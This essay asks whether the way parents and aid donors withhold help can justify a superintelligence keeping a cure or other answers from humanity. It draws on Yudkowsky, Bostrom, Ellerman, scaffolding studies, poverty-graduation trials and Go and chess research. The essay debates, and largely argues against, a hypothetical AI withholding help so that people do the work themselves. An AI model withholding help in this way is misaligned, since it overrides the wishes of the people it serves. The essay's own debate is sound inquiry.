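# Where parenting and aid analogies fail for a permanently superior helper

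## The argument from parents and donors, and the helper it is applied to

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Suppose a well-meaning one could work out a cure for a common fatal disease tonight with almost no effort. It could publish the cure in the morning, or it could withhold the cure and leave human researchers to find it, because people whose problems vanish overnight may lose the ability or the will to solve problems themselves.

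The case for a superintelligence saying nothing relies on an analogy with parents and aid donors. Parents let a child struggle with a shoelace they could tie in seconds, and thoughtful donors try to leave a country able to manage without them. Both hold back some help, and most people think they are sometimes right to. Whether a superintelligence should do the same depends on why parents and donors hold back, and on whether those reasons still apply when the helper will always be far more able than the people it helps.

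The opposite policy has an obvious appeal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the tempting plan of aligning superintelligent AI, which roughly means making it pursue the goals people want it to pursue, and then relying on it to solve everything else. The paper accepts this plan for many problems. Its reservations are about timing, because some challenges will arrive before a superintelligence can help with them, and some solutions need an early start, such as those available only while nobody knows who will end up with power. These reservations don't count against publishing a cure once a superintelligence has one. An objection to publishing it would have to rest on something else, most obviously the effect of help on the people who receive it.

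### What a superintelligence would be helping people to get

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at, starts from a puzzle about helping. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B does not help Fred by handing over A. Yudkowsky suggests that the helper could instead advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes, hand over B, destroy A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into A. The helper could also let Fred take the empty box so that he learns to choose more carefully. A parent might well do that, but it makes sense only if Fred will face more boxes and can get better at choosing.

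When Fred asks for A but in another sense wants B, Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which he wants B. Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish to be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement of the idea, gives the everyday example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. A sensible person brings the lemonade. This takes little extrapolation, because the friend lacks only one fact. Other cases take more. Someone bent on revenge against a family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization.

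For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposes that the machine act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would stop a runaway AI that was about to destroy everyone, because nearly everyone would want that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree about them. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards one particular future. Arbital presents this as an ideal for builders who already know how to align a machine with very complicated goals, and warns against trying it on the first such machine.

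On this view the superintelligence with the cure should ask whether people, thinking better than they do now, would want to have it. Yudkowsky did not answer that question, but he did guess at the general shape of the answer. People would probably want "emergency first aid" for their civilization, he wrote, and would want the machine to "not do humanity's work on our behalf" or decide their futures for them. He offered this as a guess, and in answer to a technical question about how detailed the extrapolation would have to be. (If people want only emergency measures, a rough one may do, because emergencies are where their wishes are most likely to agree.)

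Elsewhere in the same document, Yudkowsky hints at why people might want so little. He hoped the arrangement would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He also thought a superintelligence would hurt people if it argued with them or showed them its reasoning about what they really want. In his view, people should invent their own philosophies, because otherwise they may one day ask the machine what to value and learn that they have no other method left. This is an argument about dependence, though it concerns moral thinking and has no obvious bearing on medicine.

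The "emergency first aid" rule is hard to apply to the cure. A disease that kills a great many people every year looks like an emergency, but medical research looks like humanity's work. Whether the rule permits the helper to provide the cure depends on which description one picks, and the rule doesn't specify which to use.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of superintelligent machines and how to direct them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar picture from a different worry. People might resent a superintelligence that constantly watched over them and managed every detail of their affairs, even if it were perfectly benevolent and free of arrogance. They might prefer to make their own destiny as they go along and to fumble sometimes. Bostrom suggests they might want a machine that serves as a safety net, stepping in when things go catastrophically wrong and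 otherwise leaving them to fend for themselves.

Bostrom says "perhaps" because he claims only that a machine guided by extrapolated volition could turn out this way. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured a paternalistic AI, the same procedure would create one. The machine might also help set up a democratic world government, give each person a share of resources to use as they please, or shut itself down.

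Bostrom's reason for restraint also differs in kind from a parent's. His rests on a person's wish to run their own life, mistakes included, which they can have even with no prospect of getting better at it. A parent who leaves a child to tie a shoelace usually has a developmental reason, which is that withholding help now will enable the child to do without it later. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both lead the helper to hold back. Parents and donors are good evidence for the developmental reason.

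### The parent

People who compare AI to a family usually cast humans as the parents, since humans build the machines. Some reverse the roles. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, holds that aligning AI requires machines that truly care about people the way a parent cares about a child. This requirement concerns only motive, and a machine that met it could still do everything for people instead of letting them learn to do things themselves.

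Others want the superintelligence to adopt a parent's methods as well as a parent's affection, with humanity as the child. It would keep the surroundings safe enough for people to experiment and fail without serious harm, provide support and gradually withdraw it as they grow more competent, and respect values that differ from its own. Human agency would grow as civilization matures.

This account of good parenting is close to what psychologists describe. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* credits carers with producing new, intelligent, autonomous creatures. They pass on the discoveries and values of earlier generations, and they give children a protected place to explore and invent their own goals. But carers leave only some things for children to work out. They hand over a great deal outright, including most of what humanity has found out, and no parent withholds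 the germ theory of disease so that a child can discover it. The parallel supports withholding some help from people who are learning to do something themselves, but it doesn't support withholding answers in general.

Yudkowsky was wary of the comparison for another reason. He wrote that a friend should not act on a guess about what someone "really" wants if that person would not readily agree with it, because humans guess badly and have a strong tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that answer. Society recognizes some "dangerous exceptions", and Yudkowsky's example is parents and children. Modeling a superintelligence on a parent therefore means starting from a relationship in which overruling the other person is normal.

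He added that different precautions apply to humans and to genies, his stand-in for a very powerful machine. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a lethal wish and then granted it would not have helped Fred. Human helpers should show restraint partly because they are unreliable and like to interfere. A superintelligence might have neither fault, in which case that reason for restraint would not apply to it.

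### The donor

The comparison with aid has a more developed theory behind it. Ellerman (2004), in *Helping People Help Themselves*, drew on ten years at the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, and on older writing about teaching, management and therapy. Ellerman finds a "helper" and a "doer" in all these fields. The doer is the recipient, so called because recipients have to act for themselves if they are to develop at all. Parent and child are one such pair, and so are teacher and student.

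In every such pair, the helper wants the recipient to do something for the recipient's own reasons, but any reward or instruction the helper adds is a reason from outside. Ellerman quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who asked how anyone can teach a pupil to think things out for himself, since any thought the teacher hands over is the teacher's own. *External Assistance to Autonomy* (Ellerman, 2025) gives the general rule that the more directly effective outside help is, the more it will override or undercut self-help. Ellerman calls help that does either "unhelpful help".

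Overriding help replaces the recipient's will with the helper's. Ellerman's main example is the World Bank's structural adjustment lending, most notoriously in Africa. Governments received loans, often in instalments, on condition that they carried out reforms the lender chose, and a loan of this kind could carry well over a hundred conditions. Ellerman compares the lender to someone in a helicopter above a maze who can see the way out, calls down directions and adds rewards and penalties to keep people moving. He expects such reforms to be short-lived, because governments carry them out half-heartedly or sabotage them, and opponents of the reforms gain a new grievance, since going along now means bowing to foreigners.

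Undercutting help weakens the recipient's reasons to act without imposing anything, much as generous insurance can make people careless about fire. Ellerman's example comes from the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped western Europe to recover after the Second World War. In a 1952 memo Robert Marjolin, whom Ellerman describes as the plan's French architect, wrote that American aid had been a necessary remedy and would be needed for a while yet. But he called the idea that this remedy would always be available "destructive of willpower", because governments that could count on it would find it harder to adopt the painful policies that would let them pay their own way.

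Marjolin's memo records an official's fear about where things were heading. That fear was never really tested, because the programme wound down as the Korean War made other demands on American money and no permanent aid bureaucracy existed to keep the payments going. Ellerman himself counts the Marshall Plan as a bright spot. The example shows how a helper could sap a recipient's will, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

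Ellerman does not tell helpers to stop helping, either. Abolishing fire insurance would end the carelessness it encourages but also lose its benefits, and refusing all aid would have the same defect. He expressly exempts short-term disaster relief, for which he thinks there is always a valid case, though helpers should limit it in time and involve the victims in rebuilding. He also quotes Immanuel Kant, who thought that a government treating its subjects as a father treats his children would be the worst conceivable despotism. The donor comparison therefore contains a warning about the parent comparison, since much of what Ellerman dislikes in donors is that they behave like parents towards adults.

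By these standards, publishing a cure does not seem to be unhelpful help. It forces no plan on anyone, and patients do not stay ill to keep qualifying for treatment. Ellerman himself says that developing a society is a different type of task from conquering smallpox. A vaccine protects even a child who had no part in the campaign, but people do not become able to run a treasury because a visiting expert ran it for them.

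The worry has more force against help that is always available, which is what Marjolin complained about. If a superintelligence supplied every cure on request, young researchers would have less reason to spend ten years learning medicine, and the same would be true in other fields. Bostrom's safety net partly shares this problem, because people know they can count on it, and that could encourage the carelessness that Ellerman associates with generous insurance.

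### The argument, and how it could fail

Put together, the two comparisons yield an argument of four steps:

1. Good parents and donors withhold some help.
2. They are right to, because help can undermine self-reliance.
3. A superintelligence stands to humanity as parents and donors stand to the people they help.
4. So a superintelligence too should withhold some help.

Few people would dispute that good parents and donors sometimes hold back. The claim that help can undermine self-reliance is also fairly safe, though how often it does is an empirical question. The argument depends mostly on the comparison in step 3, which is fair in several respects. The superintelligence is more able than the people it helps, it knows things they don't, and its help may leave them passive.

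An argument from analogy fails when the feature that justifies the conduct in the familiar case is missing from the new one, however much else the cases share. A driving instructor and a taxi driver both drive better than the other person in the car, and both want that person to arrive safely. The instructor lets the learner park badly because the learner will soon be driving alone. A taxi driver has no such reason to hand over the wheel, because the passenger only wants to get to the station. Ellerman similarly says that anyone who carries a lesson from one field to another, as he constantly does between classrooms, factories and loan programmes, should give due weight to the differences.

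The justification for parents and donors is mostly developmental. They accept slower progress and some distress now because the recipient will later need to cope without them. If humanity will never have to cope without the superintelligence, or never could, then a superintelligence that imitates them causes the same delay and distress without the same benefit.

This would leave the conclusion unsupported but would not show it to be false. A taxi driver would have a good reason to give up the wheel if the passenger had paid to drive for an afternoon on a closed track. Ellerman, following the economist Amartya Sen, values autonomy both as a means to development and as part of development itself. If running one's own affairs is worth something in itself, a superintelligence could have reason to leave some work to people who will always need its help. Bostrom's safety net relies on a similar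 idea. But the case would then rest on the value of autonomy, and the long experience of parents and donors with dependence would support it much less.

All of this assumes that the gap is permanent. A permanently superior helper has abilities that exceed the recipient's in every relevant respect and will continue to do so. A superintelligence meets only the first of these conditions by definition. Humans might enhance their own minds, or they might learn to manage well enough without ever matching the machine. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for such growth, since he expected direct voting to replace the machine's guesses about people's wishes once people were wise enough. Permanence is therefore an assumption to test. If it holds, the analogy could fail at any of five points: parents and donors expect to hand the task over, their recipients can catch up, a grown child can look back and approve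 of the restraint, the problems they leave are usually real ones they could not simply abolish, and they allow harm along the way for the sake of later independence.

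## Help that aims to make itself unnecessary

Parents and donors usually expect their help to end in a handover, when the recipient takes over a task and the helper withdraws. For example, a child starts tying her own shoes, or a finance ministry starts writing its budget without foreign advisers. The developmental reason for withholding help depends on the prospect of handover.

People also hold back for other reasons. Suppose a mother doesn't help her son with his French homework. She may not care how he does, which is neglect. She may be busy with his sister, who is further behind, which is rationing. She may be respecting his wish to do it himself. Her reason is developmental only if she is preparing him for the exam in June, which he will have to take without her.

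In each case an observer would see a boy studying French verbs alone, but different things would get his mother to help. If she were rationing her time, a free evening would be enough. If she were respecting his wishes, he would only have to ask. If she were holding back so that he would learn, she would no longer have a reason to once she heard that the school had cancelled the exam and that he would never need French again. That news would make no difference if she were staying away because he had asked her to.

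Help can also become unnecessary without the recipient learning anything. According to *Helping self-help* (Ellerman, 2007), many aid workers see their job as like surgery, in which an expert cures a patient who could not have cured himself, and the patient then goes his own way in good health. Ellerman thinks they apply this picture far too widely, but it fits a superintelligence that publishes a cure. Once people have the cure, they need neither the helper nor the skill to find it themselves. The developmental reason therefore applies mainly to recurring tasks, such as dealing with the next disease or writing next year's budget.

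### Teaching a child to build a pyramid

Educators call teaching that works towards handover "scaffolding". David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross brought the word into psychology in 1976 to describe help that lets a child do something he could not do alone. They had watched a tutor teach children of three, four and five to build a pyramid from 21 blocks that joined with pegs and holes. *Scaffolding Analysis* (Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, 2004) describes the procedure. Each child played freely with the blocks for five minutes. The tutor then showed the child how a pair of pieces fitted together and pointed out the features that mattered. After that she tried to help as little as possible, stepping in only when the child got into difficulty or stopped working.

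A set of student notes, *Wood's role of tutors in problem solving study (1976)* (2017), describes a study of thirty children from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, ten each aged three, four and five, in sessions of twenty minutes to an hour. The three-year-olds did about 10% of their building without help, the four-year-olds 50% and the five-year-olds 75%. The kind of help that worked also changed with age. Showing children what to do succeeded 40% of the time with three-year-olds and 80% with five-year-olds, while telling them succeeded 18% and 57% of the time. According to another student's notes, *child psychology topic 4*, the three-year-olds rejected eleven of the tutor's suggestions and the older children almost none.

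These figures show that the tutor did less for children who could do more. They can't establish that doing less made any child more able, since the older children were better at the task anyway and there was no comparison group.

The 1976 paper lists six things a tutor does. *Scaffolding* (Boblett, 2012) summarizes them as catching the child's interest, simplifying the task, keeping the child on course, marking what matters, limiting frustration and demonstrating a step. Withdrawing support isn't on the list, but Boblett writes that Bruner and others added it soon afterwards. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) treats withdrawal as fundamental from the start, although Pea thinks the usual word for it, "fading", dates only from 1989. Pea, who was a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory at Oxford in the 1970s, recalls that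 the group thought of a mother's support as temporary, and says it would look strange if she kept it up once the child could manage alone.

Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, a talk he first gave in 2002, explains how a tutor fades. He ranks help in five levels:

1. a general remark, such as "It's your turn now"
2. a specific spoken hint, such as a suggestion to look for the next biggest block
3. a hint together with pointing or some other gesture
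4. a choice between two options, which leaves the child little to work out
5. a demonstration of the next step

When the learner gets into trouble, the tutor offers help at once, and offers more if the first attempt fails. When the learner succeeds with help, the tutor gives less the next time. Eventually the tutor should be "mute and inactive". Wood admits that this is hard. Tutors tend to repeat themselves at greater length, and he finds it stressful to watch someone struggle with something he could easily do himself. The tutor also can't just wait to be asked, because the children who know least are, on average, less likely to ask for help when they are in trouble and less able to use the help they get.

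Under Wood's rule, the tutor gives less help after a success and more after a failure. The tutor withholds only help that the child has just shown he can nearly do without, and never leaves a child to fail for the sake of building character. A superintelligence following this rule might stand back from medical research that was going well, but it would not keep quiet about a cure while human researchers were failing to find one. Scaffolding is therefore a poor model for the silent superintelligence, even apart from the question of permanence.

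The rule has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. It rests largely on an experiment that Wood published with Heather Wood and David Middleton in 1978. Hendrick recounts in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that they divided 32 children equally among four ways of teaching a construction task, and the children whose tutor followed the rule did far better than the rest. In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, comparing the rule with demonstrating, explaining in words, and a mixture of the two. The rule made no difference to how well the children could do the task alone afterwards.

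Hendrick points out that the eight children in the original group attempted the task far more often than their counterparts in the new study, so they may have been keener. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says the result means scaffolding works less well than people believed, not that it never works. Wood had already given up on part of the method by 2002, when he told an audience of teachers that he couldn't say in advance how long to leave a learner struggling.

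The replication counts against one method of withdrawing help, but not against withdrawing help in general, because under all four methods the tutor taught first and then left the child to do the task alone. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people learn more whenever a helper does less.

Pea calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence" instead of scaffolding, because the ability belongs to the person and the tool together. He adds that fading is impossible for many kinds of work with computers, since people can't do the work without the machine. Sherin and colleagues similarly question whether a pocket calculator is a scaffold, given that today's students may have one within reach all their lives. If pupils will never have to do sums without a calculator, a teacher who bans calculators needs a reason other than preparing them to do so, perhaps that doing sums by hand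 helps them understand numbers. A superintelligence that people can always consult is more like the calculator than the tutor with her blocks.

### Countries and households that leave aid

Donors also use a school word, "graduation", for handover. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries on very easy terms, expects its borrowers to stop borrowing from it eventually. A country graduates once its income per head is high enough and it is creditworthy enough to borrow on harder terms. South Korea stopped borrowing from the Association in 1973 and later began paying into it. In 2010 it joined the Development Assistance Committee, the main club of donor governments.

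Korea shows that a recipient can become a donor, but how much aid contributed is less clear. American aid paid for a large share of the country's imports in the 1950s, but Korea's rapid growth began in the 1960s, as that aid was shrinking. This could mean that the handover succeeded or that aid mattered little. Ellerman thinks official aid agencies had little to do with the success of East Asia as a whole. Graduation isn't always permanent, either. Sri Lanka had graduated from the Association's loans but became eligible again in 2022 after it defaulted on its debts.

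Evidence about households is better, because researchers can choose at random who gets help. Anti-poverty organizations run "graduation" programmes that give very poor families a lot of help for a limited time. In *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, Banerjee, Goldberg and colleagues (2015) tested such a programme in six countries with 10,495 participants. Families received temporary cash support, training, life-skills coaching, and access to banking and health services. When the programme finished, the researchers found significant benefits in ten areas, including assets, income, food security, health and political involvement. Three years after the start, eight of the ten benefits remained, and families were also consuming more, mostly because they earned more from self-employment. The effects lasted at least a year after all the help had ended.

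A year is a short time to judge independence. Banerjee and Esther Duflo, with Garima Sharma, later followed the Indian households for ten years. The gains grew for the first seven years and were still there in the tenth, partly because the families could more easily take up new kinds of paid work. This is about as good as evidence for handover gets, because the helper did a lot and then left, and the families were still better able to support themselves.

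However, the trial only compared families who got the programme with families who didn't. No group received help indefinitely, so the trial can't show that families gained anything from the helpers' departure. The programme also helped generously from the first day instead of leaving families to struggle. The trial is good evidence that temporary help can have lasting effects, which gives donors who can't stay a strong reason to offer it, but it is much weaker evidence about what donors who could stay should do.

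### Why parents and donors need an exit

Parents have to plan for their own absence. They grow old and may need help themselves, and they usually die decades before their children. A father who did everything for his son until the son was fifty would probably leave him helpless when nobody else was around to take over. A parent who withholds help is therefore often preparing the child for the time when the parent will no longer be able to help.

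A donor agency can outlive the people it helps, but it has a limited budget and other claimants. When the International Development Association lends to a country that could borrow elsewhere, it has less to lend to poorer governments. Teachers have limited time. The reading lessons that Wood discussed last about half an hour, and then the teacher has other children to see. Even if a donor or teacher would like to keep helping one recipient forever, others also have a claim to that help.

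A superintelligence may have neither reason for leaving. Software doesn't age, and people can copy it and restore it from backups. It can also work with many people at once. It would still run on a finite number of chips, so it might have to ration some work, but publishing a cure for a million patients takes no more effort than publishing it for one.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the helper leaving. Suppose a helper produces 10 units in each period. The recipient produces only 4, but improves by 1 unit with each period of practice until reaching 10. The recipient can learn only with the helper's guidance, and the helper can't produce anything while guiding.

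In the first period of practice, the two of them get 4 units instead of 10, a loss of 6. In the next, they get 5 and lose 5. This goes on until the recipient reaches 10, so they lose 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 units while the recipient learns.

If the helper then leaves, a trained recipient produces 10 units a period, while an untrained one would have produced 4. The extra 6 units a period add up to 18 after three periods and 24 after four, so the recipient makes up the 21 units lost to training in the fourth period. After ten periods, the recipient is 39 units better off for having learned.

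If the helper never leaves, training the recipient does not recover the 21 units. The helper would have kept producing 10 units a period, and the trained recipient can produce no more than that.

The lost output rises steeply if the helper improves and the recipient can't. If the helper's output grows to 100 while the human ceiling stays at 10, each period in which the recipient does the task loses at least 90 units, and the six periods of learning lose 561 in total. Even if this helper did leave, the recipient would need 94 periods to make up that loss.

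These numbers are based on the assumptions that the helper is certain to stay and keep working, and that the pair must choose between practice and production. They include only output, not the value of enjoying the work or being someone who can do it. People can often practise without giving up production. A medical student can study a disease that already has a cure, and can practise on old cases without leaving any patient untreated. Learning this way would reduce output much less, but then the helper would have no need to withhold anything.

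A superior helper could still choose to leave. A superintelligence could announce that it would leave in twenty years, which would give people an excellent reason to start learning medicine. But it would have created that reason itself, whereas a father doesn't choose to be mortal so that his daughter will have a reason to learn to cook. Unless the superintelligence had an independent reason to leave, it couldn't use its planned departure to justify withholding help now, because it would have arranged the departure only to make withholding help worthwhile.

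### Donors that never leave

One could object that real donors are not so different from a permanent helper. Many countries have received aid for decades, with no end in sight, and donors still try not to do everything for them. If donors can be right to hold back without ever leaving, perhaps a superintelligence can be right to do the same.

Donors who hold back help usually say they are working towards handover, even when they don't achieve it. For Ellerman, the assumed goal of development assistance is that recipients come to run their own development. A physiotherapist can justify putting a patient through painful exercises because she expects him to walk again, even if he never does. But if she has treated hundreds of patients this way and none of them has walked, she can no longer justify the pain on those grounds. Similarly, the aim of handover can justify a donor's restraint, but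 a record of donors who never left would be a reason to doubt their methods. It would not be a precedent for withholding help when there is no prospect of handover.

Ellerman thinks exits are rare partly because the helping professions make their living from people who need help. A helper who tries to make others self-reliant is working to abolish his own job, so Ellerman is not surprised that so many hand out fish instead of teaching people to fish. Money also changes what recipients do. A donor's first project may be one that local people already wanted, but once word gets out that there is "a large open checkbook in town", people invent projects to attract the money, and the donor ends up creating the initiatives it meant to respond to. In a chapter for Fukuda-Parr, Lopes and Malik's *Capacity for development* (2002), Ellerman adds that donors should strictly separate their development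 work from relief for people who could help themselves.

On this account, donors fail to leave because of their incentives and the effects of their money. Better donors might address both, so a donor can still sincerely hope to leave. (It is fair to question any helper's sincerity, since colonial governments promised independence too.) A superintelligence that knew it would always be there and always do the task better would have no such hope, so it could not say that its restraint was preparing people to manage without it.

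The developmental reason for a helper to make itself unnecessary no longer applies when the helper is permanently superior and never has to leave, because the recipient will never need to do the task alone and wouldn't produce more by doing so. The difference in ability isn't enough to remove this reason, since a parent is far more able than a small child and still has it. The reason would apply again if people could one day do the task better than the helper, or if the helper had to leave.

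A helper may still have other reasons to hold back. If a school cancels a boy's French exam and he will never need French again, his mother can no longer cite the exam or his future needs as a reason not to help. But if he still likes working out the verbs himself and has asked her not to tell him the answers, she has as good a reason to keep quiet as she had before.

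## Whether humans could ever catch up

A girl of six can't cook a meal, fill in a tax return or beat her mother at chess. By thirty she may cook and do her own taxes but still lose to her mother at chess. That wouldn't mean her upbringing had failed, because she needed to be able to live without her mother's help, which is a much lower standard than becoming her mother's equal.

"Catching up" can mean matching the helper (parity) or becoming able to manage well enough alone (sufficiency). Parents and donors aim for sufficiency. South Korea, for example, stopped borrowing from the International Development Association long before it was as rich as the countries that paid for the loans. The comparison with parents would therefore not fail just because humans could never equal a superintelligence.

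The helper may also be improving. Suppose a recipient produces 4 units a year and adds 1 unit to that output every year, while the helper starts at 10 units and increases its output by 10% a year. After six years the recipient produces 10 units, as much as the helper did at the start, but the helper now produces nearly 18. After twenty years the recipient produces 24 and the helper 67. If 10 units a year is enough to live on, the recipient has been self-sufficient since the sixth year, even though the gap has grown from 6 units to 43.

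Humans could catch up on any task that has a limit on performance they can reach. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw, so a bright eight-year-old who has worked out the game plays it as well as any superintelligence ever will. Catching up is much more doubtful in medicine or mathematics, where there is always something harder to do next.

Unlike a six-year-old, humanity already manages without a more capable helper. It manages badly in some ways, and millions of people die every year of diseases that nobody can cure. If this still counts as managing well enough, people are already self-sufficient and only need to stay that way. Maintaining an adult's skills takes much less effort than raising a child. Hospital staff, for example, can rehearse for a power cut without turning off the lights during an operation. If it doesn't count, perhaps because people are creating dangers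 they can't control, humanity still needs to become self-sufficient.

### A breathing space to grow up

Samantha Atkins raised this issue in a question that Yudkowsky answered at the end of his 2004 proposal. Atkins liked the goal of stopping humanity from destroying itself, but objected that the machine would still be "a solution outside of humanity". Atkins said that, whether or not one called it a parent, it would be an alien "gift" to fix what humanity could not. Atkins asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead, using each gain in intelligence to achieve the next.

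Yudkowsky replied that he meant the arrangement to last only until humanity had used its breathing space to grow up, though he acknowledged that there might be a better solution.

This growing up would end with the later switch to direct voting. At first people's actual decisions would have some influence, but the machine could overrule them when it predicted that their future selves would be horrified. As people learned more and became wiser, their decisions would come closer to what they would want on reflection, and the machine would have less to correct, until people's votes decided the outcome. Yudkowsky was pleased that this follows from the machine's basic task of working out what people want, so he didn't have to add it as a special rule.

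The original proposal therefore assumes a handover, and anyone who says a superintelligence would never hand over must account for this. But the machine would hand over only the power to decide. A patient can decide whether to have an operation without being able to perform one, and voters can choose a government without knowing as much economics as the finance minister. Direct voting requires people to have good enough judgement, and it could work even if the machine always remained better at medicine. The prospect of direct voting gives the machine a reason to let people practise making decisions together, including some bad ones, but no reason to keep quiet about a cure, because voters aren't preparing to take over medical research.

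A child legally becomes an adult at a fixed age, whatever her parents think of her judgement, but under Yudkowsky's proposal people's votes become decisive only once the machine predicts that they won't regret them. If the machine kept overruling people, they might be unable to tell whether it was right to. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and refuse it, but only before the machine was irrevocably set going.

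Yudkowsky also answered the complaint about an alien gift by saying he was happy to give his institute and its donors the moral responsibility for the fix. They were human and they intended it, so he called it humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". This is reasonable as a claim about credit, but it doesn't make anyone more competent, just as hiring an accountant doesn't teach someone to do their own taxes.

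Yudkowsky's reply shows that a helper could plan for a handover, but not that people can develop far enough for one, or how much they would learn from a helper far ahead of them.

### What Go players learned

Board games offer some evidence, because machines have been better than people at them for years and researchers can measure how well people play. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American's summary, the quality of human play stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game.

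*Computers and chess masters*, a paper on how AI has changed elite players, describes an analysis by Choi and colleagues, which found that play improved after a strong program became freely available in early 2017. The gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Korean players who were in the army without access to the program did not improve significantly, while those with access did. This is a good reason to credit the program rather than some other change in training. The players had also learned something, since they made the better moves themselves during games.

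The machines improved too, and much faster. In 2017 a newer version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that a few months later, that version lost 89–11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, when no human was above 3,900. Under the usual rating formula, a human that far behind would win fewer than one game in 1,500.

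In July 2026, ten years after Lee's defeat, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo 2–1, the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, which the newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, said was worth about 17 points. It also reported that Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game, then won the next two largely by avoiding fights and protecting his lead.

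Most people in the Go world had thought that even one win would be a good result for Shin, who trains with AI, and KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who had the same handicap. His result is therefore impressive, but Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) notes that he still needed a handicap. Professionals have improved by learning from machines but are still far from matching them.

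People had also discovered a lot on their own. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that openings changed sharply in 2018 but soon settled down again. Players still mainly used the families of openings that people had developed over the twentieth century, and programs trained without human games had converged on much the same ones. Beheim sees this as a credit to humanity's ability to solve problems collectively. The finding is encouraging for sufficiency, but most of the game comes after the opening, and a player who opens as well as the machine can still lose there.

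### Following an answer and finding one

According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), Go professionals now try to copy AI moves as closely as they can, even when they don't know the reasons behind them. Even a player who understands a move might not have been able to find it. Similarly, most people can check that a crossword answer fits the squares, and many can see how the clue works once someone explains it, but far fewer could have solved it themselves.

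*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn ideas that a machine had discovered. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns behind its plans. They first kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, then narrowed these to the ones that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, though many of the candidates may have been familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

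Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining ideas. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Together, they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, although one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

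One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasteful detour worked because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and gain an advantage.

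Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It involved only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. A player could also choose AlphaZero's move without fully understanding it. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), included an idea that one grandmaster failed to learn. Still, the players had to apply the ideas to positions they hadn't studied, which takes more than copying.

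Some machine knowledge may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which do more to produce the network's strong play. Perhaps people just lack words for what happens in those layers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a helper can teach everything it knows.

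Mathematics shows the difference between following a result and finding it more clearly. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, was that if a rule uses polynomials to move every point in a space to some point in the same space, and can be reversed close to every point, then it can be reversed as a whole. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he found it with the company's model Fable 5.

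Checking it was easy. The rule sends three different points to the same place, so someone who knows only that a point ended up there can't tell where it started. A short calculation confirms that the rule can be reversed near every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample with a proof-checking program in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

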